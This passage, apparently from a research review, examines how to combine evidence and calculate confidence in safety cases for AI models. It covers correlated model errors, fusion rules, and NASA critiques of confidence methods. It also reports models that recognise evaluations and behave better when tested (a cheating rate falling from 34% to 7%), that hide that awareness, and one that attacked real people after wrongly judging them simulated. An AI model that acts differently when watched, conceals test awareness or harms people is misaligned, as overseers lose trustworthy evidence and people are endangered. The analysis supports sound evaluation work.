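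*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments, with mixed results, on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In a third, adjusting test awareness inside models shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that treats recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities. A high recognition rate may therefore be weak evidence of the other two.

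The most worrying recent result is for Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and telling a model that it is in a benchmark is different from the model suspecting this itself. Still, if Fable 5.2 recognises several evaluation suites as tests, their clean results could all come from the same change in behaviour.

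Counting how often models mention a test probably misses many cases where they recognize one. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had influenced them.

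A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens favourable results more than unfavourable ones, because a saboteur has a reason to behave well in tests but few models have a reason to behave badly only in tests. A model might attack something because it believes the target is simulated, but that belief can be wrong. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during an AISI evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replications the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the invented example, the possibility that the model recognised the tests should therefore lower the weight of Suites A and B without automatically lowering that of Audit C.

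### Models that make the same mistakes

A developer could give Suite B a grader from a different company, but different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

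A formula for averaging estimates shows what this costs. If *k* sources have equally large, normally distributed errors, and every pair correlates at ρ, together they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Three sources at 0.77 are worth 1.18, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.77, or 1.3. Three sources at 0.2, in the middle of the human range, are worth 2.1. Forecasts of yes-or-no events don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly, so these are rough figures.

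*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Switching to a grader from another company is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Improving both graders might also make their remaining errors more alike.

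The same problem arises when several language models are asked for a network's probabilities. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models with little data. Across its benchmarks, the errors of each pair of the three language models correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, so three models that agree on a prior may provide hardly more information than one.

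None of these studies measured whether models overlook the same acts of sabotage, which is what matters for Suites A and B.

### When a language model counts evidence twice

Language models also combine evidence, for example when they pool the answers of several agents. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether they allow for dependence between pieces of evidence. Each of 2,976 invented cases had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports each. Each report had a 0.65 probability of being correct. The dependence among a source's reports ranged from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies). The prompt gave all these details, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly for every case.

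The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last two columns show the average squared error of two simple rules, measured against the correct probability.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error if every report counts fully | Error if only each source's first report counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.045 |
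| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.91 | 0.030 | 0 |

Haiku gave three copies almost the weight of three independent reports. With a prior of 0.5, that weight would produce a probability of 0.86, but the correct answer is 0.65. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at the two middle levels, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the prior. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, but Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the difference.

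Telling a model to count each source once, a common remedy, can increase its error. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. The instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were copies. A better simple rule gave each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports. Its error was 0.019 for independent reports, and at the other levels its error was never higher than that of either rule in the table.

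The models in this experiment were told exactly how dependent the reports were. A model summarising a safety case would first have to detect that two suites share a grader, so good performance here doesn't show that it would combine the suites' results correctly.

### Limits when the dependence is unknown

An assessor can put limits on the probability that two events both occur without knowing how they depend on each other. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. If events *X* and *Y* have probabilities *x* and *y*, the probability that both occur can't exceed the smaller of *x* and *y*, because every case in which both occur is a case in which *X* occurs and also one in which *Y* occurs.

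For the lower limit, start from the probability that at least one event occurs:

P(*X* or *Y*) = *x* + *y* − P(*X* and *Y*).

The subtraction is there because *x* + *y* counts the overlap twice. The left side can't exceed 1, so P(*X* and *Y*) must be at least *x* + *y* − 1, and it can't be negative. Therefore

max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) ≤ P(*X* and *Y*) ≤ min(*x*, *y*).

Putting these limits back into the equation gives

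max(*x*, *y*) ≤ P(*X* or *Y*) ≤ min(1, *x* + *y*).

An unsafe model passes Suite A with probability 0.2 and Suite B with probability 0.3, so it passes both with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If the probability of passing both is 0.2, Suite B adds nothing, and the probability of safety after all three results is 0.67. If it is 0, the two passes would prove that the model is safe.

The probability that an unsafe model passes both suites could be 0 only if each suite caught every unsafe model that the other misses. This is implausible for two suites that share a generator and grader, because they are more likely to miss the same models. The earlier range of 0.67 to 0.87 therefore assumes that this probability is at least 0.06, its value if the suites are independent. The assessor should state this extra assumption, which could be wrong if a developer designed Suite B specifically to catch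 what Suite A misses.

### Seven formulas for three supports

Bloomfield and Rushby give several formulas for combining the supports of a claim and recommend choosing among them based on how the supports relate to the claim and to one another. Their example has three supports with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Formula | What the supports do | Assumption about dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
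| 1 − sum of doubts | All must hold | None | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All must hold | Independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All must hold, each building on the last | Stated as conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
| Average | Each covers an equal part of the claim | The parts don't overlap | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Each covers a part of the claim, with unequal importance | The parts don't overlap | 0.86 |
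| Largest confidence | Each removes doubts about the whole claim | The strongest removes every doubt that the others do | 0.9 |
| 1 − product of doubts | Each removes doubts about the whole claim | Independent | 0.997 |

Each doubt is one minus a confidence, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They sum to 0.45 and multiply to 0.003. The conditional chain multiplies 0.9 by 0.89, the confidence in the second support given the first, and by 0.95, the confidence in the third given the first two. The published result for the weighted average is 0.865, but the weights and confidences printed beside it give 0.86.

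The range from 0.55 to 0.997 comes mainly from differences in the role the supports play in the argument. Barrett and colleagues' safety case, for example, included a claim that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect the problem (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and remove the system (56%). Each confidence was estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, so multiplying them is exact and gives about 22%. The sum of doubts would give zero. Adding another necessary step could not raise the 22%.

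When supports for a claim work by removing doubts, adding another can only raise confidence or leave it unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby treat doubt about a claim as the set of scenarios in which the claim is false. Testing rules out some of these scenarios and analysis of the code rules out others, so confidence depends on the total probability of the scenarios that at least one of them rules out.

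The averages suit supports that each cover only their own part of the claim, such as separate tests of coding and email.

When all three supports must hold, confidence could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.8, and assuming independence gives 0.612. If the supports tend to hold or fail together, the true figure is higher. When each support instead removes doubts about the same claim, confidence could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, and assuming independence gives 0.997. If the supports tend to remove the same doubts, the true figure is lower. Assuming independence therefore usually understates confidence when every step is necessary, and overstates it when several test suites support the same claim.

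Assuming independence can cause a large error when each support is weak. Two supports of 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not.

They also multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the conditions for the formula hold. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and code analysis gives 90%. Together, if independent, they give 99.5%. With 90% confidence that the two are diverse and independent enough, this falls to 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. That seems too low if the only worry is overlap, because the combined confidence would be at least 95% even if the analysis added nothing. Weighting the two cases gives

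0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99.

The lower figure would make more sense if the worry were a fault, such as a broken grader, that made both kinds of evidence worthless.

### The cautious rule and the two kinds of fusion

Thierry Denœux proposed the cautious rule for combining belief functions whose evidence may overlap. The rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a piece of evidence with itself changes nothing. Dempster's rule is not idempotent, so combining Suite A with a copy of itself would raise belief in safety from 0.8 to 0.96.

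For simple sources that support the same conclusion, like Suites A and B in the invented example, the cautious rule keeps the smallest uncommitted amount. Suite A leaves 0.2 uncommitted and Suite B leaves 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies these to get 0.06, which gives a belief in "safe" of 0.94. The cautious rule keeps 0.2, so the belief stays at 0.8, and twenty more suites that each support "safe" at 0.8 or less would not change it. Audit C supports "unsafe", so it still counts separately. Adding C and rescaling gives a belief in "safe" of 0.62, the same as if nobody had run Suite B.

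The cautious rule discards real evidence when the suites are independent. Shao and colleagues measured this kind of loss with their first-report rule, which was accurate when the reports were copies and least accurate when they were independent. The cautious rule also leaves Suite A's 0.8 unchanged, so the assessor still has to discount that figure if it doesn't account for the chance that models recognise the tests.

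In subjective logic, the assessor chooses between cumulative fusion, which gave a belief of 0.86 for the two suites, and averaging fusion, which gave 0.76. Averaging is also idempotent, but it gives less than Suite A's 0.8 because B's smaller support lowers the average. The lower belief is reasonable if A and B are two imperfect readings of the same events. If B only reran some of A's tests, the developer would still have all of A's evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.8.

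When only part of Suite B's evidence is new, the assessor can count just that part. Suite A was equivalent to eight favourable observations and Suite B to 4.67. If half of Suite B's observations are new, the total is 10.33 and the belief is 10.33/12.33, or 0.84.

Jøsang's comparison with sensors suggests using cumulative fusion when sources observe a process at different times. For AI evaluations, different timing isn't enough to establish independence. A model could recognise two suites as tests even if they ran a month apart and shared no scenarios.

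### What the assessor has to supply

The methods differ in what the assessor must know about the two suites. The figures below include Audit C and use a prior or base rate of 0.5 where a method needs one.

| Method | If B is independent of A | If B is treated as a repeat | What the assessor supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.87 | 0.67 | The chance that an unsafe model passes both suites |
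| Dempster–Shafer theory | Belief 0.86 | Belief 0.62, with the cautious rule | A judgement that the evidence is distinct, or may overlap |
| Subjective logic | Projected probability 0.77 | 0.65, with averaging | Whether to add the observations or average them |
| Imprecise probabilities | Top of the range, 0.87 | Bottom of the range, 0.67 | Limits on the dependence |
| Baconian count | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Which doubts each suite removes |

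The Bayesian network needs the most detailed information, but it can represent partial dependence, as it did when the hidden cause gave 0.77. It can also represent a shared cause whose effect differs between suites. The cautious rule needs the least information, so it is useful when nobody has investigated the overlap. Imprecise probabilities work well when the assessor can defend limits on a probability but not a single figure.

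The Baconian count avoids this kind of double counting because repeating a test removes no new doubt. But a shared flaw can still make the count wrong. If the same faulty check convinces assessors that the grader works and that the scenarios are realistic, they will remove two doubts when they should have removed neither.

### Finding shared causes and reporting the range

In practice, an assessor can look for shared flaws before choosing a formula:

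1. For each source, record where the scenarios came from, which model graded them, what software ran the test, who reviewed the results and which version of the model they tested.
2. Mark everything that appears more than once. Add anything the model itself could bring to every test, such as recognising that it is being tested.
3. For each shared item, work out what a failure would do. A faulty grader might clear an unsafe model in both suites, while a shared logging error might affect neither verdict.
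4. Change one shared item at a time. Regrade the same transcripts with another model or with people, rewrite the scenarios from a different starting point, or add and remove clues that the task is a test.
5. Plant unsafe acts, or deliberately build unsafe models, and count how many get past *both* suites as well as how many get past each.
6. Calculate the result under independence and under complete overlap, and report both if nobody can narrow the range.

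Step 5 is the easiest for developers to overlook, because separate pass rates don't reveal the dependence. Suppose a developer builds 100 unsafe models, of which 20 pass Suite A and 30 pass Suite B. If the suites were independent, about six models would pass both. If 18 do, the joint likelihood ratio for the two passes is 1/0.18, or 5.6, and the probability of safety with Audit C's alarm is 0.69. The developer should still report a range around that probability, because models deliberately built to be unsafe may differ from models that become saboteurs by accident.

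Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar "what if" calculations when the correlation is unknown, followed by a closer look if the difference matters. It matters here for a developer who requires a 0.8 probability of safety, because the range runs from 0.67 to 0.87. The developer can also calculate where the decision changes. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and Audit C multiplies the odds by 0.4, so the two suites together need a likelihood ratio of at least 10. An unsafe model must therefore have no more than a 10% chance of passing both. If that chance is 18%, the developer should hold the model back or find a test that doesn't share the suites' flaws.

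## Do calculated confidence figures deserve trust?

The release decision for the invented model depended on whether a calculated probability was above or below 0.8. Even if the arithmetic is correct, claims rated at 0.8 may not turn out to be true about eight times in ten. Engineers have proposed ways of calculating confidence in a whole safety case since the 1990s, but few people have checked the results against anything outside the calculation.

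A wrong confidence figure can do a lot of damage. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for the overall risk from a system:

risk = *P* × (risk if the safety case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong),

where *P* is confidence in the case. Suppose the risk of serious sabotage is 1 in 10,000 if the case is right and 1 in 10 if it is wrong. With 99% confidence, the overall risk is about 0.11%. If the confidence should have been 90%, the risk is about 1%, or nine times as high.

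### Counterexamples from NASA

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method such as subjective logic, and one uses a weighted average. The inventors had usually supported each technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer.

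In their NASA study, Graydon and Holloway examined whether the techniques' figures could support a decision to put a system into service, which is a separate question from Graydon's objection to counting doubts. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the situation but kept the inventors' own formulas and similar weights, so that nobody could easily blame the results on misuse. Nine techniques gave implausible answers. The other three had no example suitable for modifying, so they didn't pass either.

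One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. In it, a system has 21 hazards, and the method averages the support for each hazard being under control. The table shows what happens to the top claim when some of the evidence turns bad.

| Situation | Support for safety | Support against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good evidence on all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
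| Operating history shows hazard 21 occurring far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| The proof about hazard 20 turns out to be worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same worthless proof, with hazards 1 to 19 regrouped as one | 0.079 as published, 0.555 when recalculated | 0.053 as published, 0.370 when recalculated | 0.868 as published, 0.075 when recalculated |

In the second row, engineers have seen one hazard occur far more often than the safety limit allows. Support for the claim about that hazard falls from 0.815 to 0.326, but support for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.777, because the good evidence about the other 20 hazards masks the bad evidence about this one. Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six techniques.

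In the last row, the system and evidence are the same as in the row above, but the analysts divide up the hazards differently, and the published support for safety drops from 0.765 to 0.079. Most of that drop comes from an arithmetic mistake. The three remaining supports (0.8, 0.05 and 0.815) add up to 1.665, which the method's formula divides by 3 to give 0.555. The published figure matches a division by 21, the old number of hazards.

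The counterexample still holds in a milder form, since regrouping alone lowers support by 0.21. But the researchers' conclusion that the regrouped argument becomes unacceptable probably doesn't hold. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument because its uncommitted share was very high relative to its support, and here an uncommitted share of 0.075 is not high relative to support of 0.555. On the corrected figures, the method would therefore probably accept a system with worthless evidence about one of its three hazards.

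A Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012 has the opposite problem, because its output barely changes with an important input. The network calculates confidence that a system is safe, given that the system's makers have eliminated the hazards on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the result is 89.5%. Raising that confidence to 99.9% gives 90.0%, and cutting it to 0.1%, which means near certainty that the list is missing hazards, still gives 86.4%.

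Another network, from a project called SERENE, treats the frequency of failures separately from their severity. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same frequencies and the same severities, paired differently. In one, the most severe failure is among the rarest, and in the other it is the most common. The expected harm differs by a factor of about a million, but the network gives both systems the same result. An AI evaluator who made this mistake couldn't distinguish a model that often makes typing errors and almost never sabotages anything from one that does the reverse.

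Some failures come from the questions that assessors answer before any calculation starts. In Nair and colleagues' technique, assessors rate a hazard log partly by answering whether there is information on the competence of the people behind it. Records showing that those people are incompetent would count as a yes, so the technique could produce a very high confidence figure for a log that one incompetent engineer wrote and another checked.

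The study also found that few of the techniques came with a clear rule for using the result. Without one, a reader who learns that confidence is 80% can't tell whether that is enough for release. No one had identified a trustworthy source for the input figures either.

Counterexamples like these show that a technique can fail badly, but not that it does worse than unaided judgement on average. The researchers accept that an imperfect technique might still be the best available, but point out that only experiments or historical studies could establish this.

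### Which counterexamples the reply answers

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 with a new method for calculating confidence. Their main answer is to check soundness before calculating anything, as described earlier. A claim with worthless evidence would fail that check, and the operating history would count as an unresolved doubt, so averaging could not hide either problem.

This deals with the masking cases as published, although the check provides the protection, not the formula. Masking can still occur among claims that pass the check. Suppose assessors accept 20 claims at 99% confidence and one at 80%. The average is 98%, which looks fine, but the 80% claim may be the one that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to expose weak claims of this kind, and it will if somebody looks at the individual figures as well as the top-level one.

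They also have a good solution to the problem that the hazard list hardly affected the network's result. Their method multiplies confidence in the claims about individual hazards, here 90%, by confidence that the list is complete. The product is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. At 0.1% the product would be 0.09%, but the argument would already have failed the soundness check.

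The reply on regrouping hazards is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two claims, one with 95% confidence and the other with 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because dividing a test campaign into ten parts would leave less confidence in each part.

That is true of dividing evidence, but the counterexample divides a claim. If an assessor is 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control, they must be at least 95% confident about each one, since the joint claim is true only if every part is. Splitting the claim therefore raises the average to at least 90.9%.

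Weighting the hazards is a better solution. If the regrouped hazard in the NASA example counts 19 times as much as each of the others, support for safety stays at 0.765. Bloomfield and Rushby's method includes a weighted average, so it can handle this case, but someone has to justify the weights. Keeping confidence in the merged claim at 0.8 is reasonable if one proof covers all 19 hazards and is either right or wrong. If the 19 claims could fail independently, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.014.

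A different objection concerns Cyra and Górski's method, which in some cases multiplies beliefs together. Suppose an assessor is sure that four of 20 hazards are under control, and has very high confidence about 13 others and high confidence about the remaining three. The method gives a grade of very low confidence in safety. It gives the same grade when the assessor is sure that 19 hazards are under control and has almost no evidence about the other one.

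Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism and no longer recommend their older multiplication formula for general use. They may be conceding too much, because if 20 hazards each have an independent 95% chance of being under control, and any one of them could cause a disaster, the chance that all are under control is only 36%. A better criticism is that a single grade doesn't distinguish many small doubts from one large one, though the two need different remedies.

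The two sides also disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers had interpreted the words "fair chance" differently beforehand. But they also cite the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers worried about seals in cold weather. Graydon and Holloway argue that a number no more accurate than a word may be more dangerous because readers trust it more, which seems right whenever nobody has tested the number.

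### Experiments and surveys

The NASA researchers found only two direct tests of any of the twelve techniques. In one, Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on safety arguments. They divided the students into three groups, one for each type of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments, with ratings for the premises or for the separate lines of support, and judged how strongly the conclusion followed. Students repeated some judgements so that Cyra and Górski could measure consistency.

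| Comparison | Typical difference, in levels of the rating scale |
|---|---|
| A student's first and repeated answers | 0.62 to 1.03 |
| A student's answer and the formula's result | 0.66 to 1.10 |

The close match is only weak evidence for the method, because Cyra and Górski calibrated the scales on the same answers. They could have tested it more fairly by calibrating it on some answers and predicting the rest. An error of one level also matters, because it could turn "high confidence" into "very high confidence".

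For the other test, Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and then asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts may have wanted to be encouraging, since they had just watched the inventors present their work. More importantly, they had no data on the technique's accuracy, so the survey measured how much the technique appealed to them.

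### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. The participants came from industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail, and averaged 16 years' experience in this kind of work. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript and then compared their labels.

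| Way of gaining confidence | Participants who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| A quantitative method, on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen participants viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some didn't know whether the methods worked, and others doubted that people could turn what they knew into reliable numbers. One worried about telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident a system wouldn't hurt anyone, because the regulator would ask how the company had proved that. The participant who viewed the methods positively found it useful to give experts a provisional probability and let them react to it.

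Eleven of the 13 critics knew about quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, so their opinions aren't evidence that the figures are inaccurate. The proportions may not hold across the field either, because the researchers recruited people they already knew professionally. But the interviews do show that there is very little experience by which to judge the methods.

The interviews contain better evidence that it helps to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. One participant's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it started looking for defeaters. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and around 12 were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests the search was useful even without a confidence figure.

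Reviewers can miss things too, and one participant thought people relied on peer review too much. Nine of the 19 participants raised the problem of how to tell whether a confidence assessment is trustworthy, and some of them were thinking of qualitative methods. Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence therefore applies to expert judgement as well as to calculation.

### CERTUS and stable results

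In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) developed a language called CERTUS, partly in response to these interviews. Assessors describe their belief in each piece of evidence with terms such as "very high" or "uncertain". They also write or choose rules for how belief in supporting claims determines belief in the claim above them. One ready-made rule gives that claim the lowest belief among its supporting claims.

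CERTUS includes a procedure for deciding whether to release a system. Before assessing the evidence, the developer sets a condition such as "belief in the top claim must be at least very high". In one example, a car's cruise control must not make the car less safe when it is switched off. An unresolved doubt about unintended effects on the car's electronics leaves belief in the top claim at "uncertain", so the developer can't release the system. The procedure answers the NASA complaint about missing decision rules, although someone still has to choose the condition.

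Diemert tested whether results change merely because an argument gets deeper or wider. Every piece of evidence received the same belief, and the tests compared CERTUS with a Bayesian network method and a Dempster–Shafer method. These are the results for one claim with five supports:

| Belief in each support | Network, all supports needed | Network, any support enough | CERTUS ready-made rules |
|---|---|---|---|
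| 0.9, or "very high" | 0.59 | Almost 1 | Very high |
| 0.5, or "uncertain" | 0.03 | 0.97 | Uncertain |
| 0.1, or "very opposed" | 0.00001 | 0.41 | Very opposed |

The Dempster–Shafer method gave the same numbers as the network in its simplest settings. CERTUS returned the original belief every time under all three of its ready-made rules. Diemert acknowledges that this follows from how the rules work, since the lowest of five equal beliefs, for example, is that same belief.

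Taking the lowest belief as the result would also solve both problems in the NASA hazard example. One badly controlled hazard would determine the result, and regrouping the others wouldn't change it.

But a stable result can still be inaccurate. If the five supports are independent and the claim needs all of them, the network's 59% is correct, and an assessor who reported "very high" would be hiding a real risk. The CERTUS rule makes more sense if the supports share the same doubt, or if "very high" describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the claim. The tests show that the ready-made rules behave predictably, but they can't show which interpretation fits a particular safety case.

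### A trial on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for advanced AI. The case was meant to show that a model lacked the ability to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Some of the probabilities in the calculation were forecasts, such as how likely executives were to take a model offline when their emergency plan required it.

To get such forecasts, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds,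 whether or not those answers were right.

The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The copies gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and were better calibrated on these questions.

This is stronger evidence than most confidence methods have, because it compares probabilities with what happened. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 40 of 100 events occur, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, even without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. General forecasting questions may also be a poor guide to questions about AI safety. There was some sign that the copies disagreed more on questions they got wrong (*p* = 0.053). If this result replicates, their disagreement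 could be a rough measure of second-order uncertainty.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the copies to assess eight doubts about the cyber case. The estimated probability that a doubt was justified was between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 percentage points, so the procedure was fairly repeatable. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, which repeating the procedure wouldn't reveal. The seven high estimates are also partly a product of the exercise, because the researchers expected developers to deal with most of these doubts before relying on the case.

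The calculation also showed that when a conclusion depends on several claims all being true, each claim needs higher confidence than the conclusion. One fragment of the case had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 100 components, each would need 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be very hard to achieve for claims about future human decisions.

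That requirement depends on how the argument is structured. If two independent lines of support would each be enough alone, each needs only about 78% confidence to give 95% together. A developer who can't make every step in a chain of reasoning almost certain may therefore do better to look for a separate argument for the same claim that doesn't share the chain's flaws, if one exists.

The same fragment produced the two scores mentioned earlier for taking a dangerous model offline within a week. Adding up the doubts gave 0, and multiplying the confidences gave about 22%. The 22% falls to 17% if the calculation includes the researchers' 80% confidence that detection, revision and shutdown would follow one another without delay.

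Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs for illustration, so neither score describes a real developer. But a manager who received only one score could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### What would show that a figure is right?

Graydon and Holloway suggest three kinds of research that could test a confidence method.

| Test | What success would establish | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: different assessors apply the method to the same argument | The result depends mainly on the argument and not on who assessed it | Students were roughly consistent with themselves, and copies of one language model gave similar averages |
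| Stability under rewording: assessors apply it to different but acceptable arguments for the same system | The result doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to write the case | CERTUS's ready-made rules passed a narrow version with equal beliefs |
| Prediction: researchers compare confidence with later accidents and incidents | Higher confidence goes with fewer failures | None for any method discussed here |

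None of these studies shows full repeatability, which would require separate teams of experienced assessors to rate the same safety case and reach similar results. Even full repeatability wouldn't be enough to justify trusting the figures, because a method that always gives "medium confidence" is perfectly repeatable.

A proper test of stability would have several teams each write their own safety case for the same system. The teams would choose different hazards, wording and evidence, so this would be a much harder test than adding identical branches to a diagram. The test would also have to include systems that differ in safety, because otherwise a method that always reports "medium" would pass.

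Prediction is the only one of the three that could show whether the numbers are right. If a method gives 95% confidence to each of 100 unrelated claims, about five should turn out to be false. Fifteen false claims would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Very high figures take much longer to check. Researchers would need to check about 430 independent claims rated at 99.3%, and find none false, to show with 95% confidence that such claims are false no more than 0.7% of the time.

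Serious accidents are too rare to supply so many results, and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. AI developers could start with smaller claims they can settle quickly, such as whether a monitor will catch a planted attack or whether a model will stay inside its sandbox. They would have to record their confidence before seeing each result and let someone outside the company compare the two.

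Good predictions about these smaller claims would be useful, but they wouldn't show that the figure for the top claim is right. Developers tend to release only the models they are confident in, so they would rarely learn what would have happened if they had released the others. They might also count a prediction of safety as correct when a model's sabotage went undetected.
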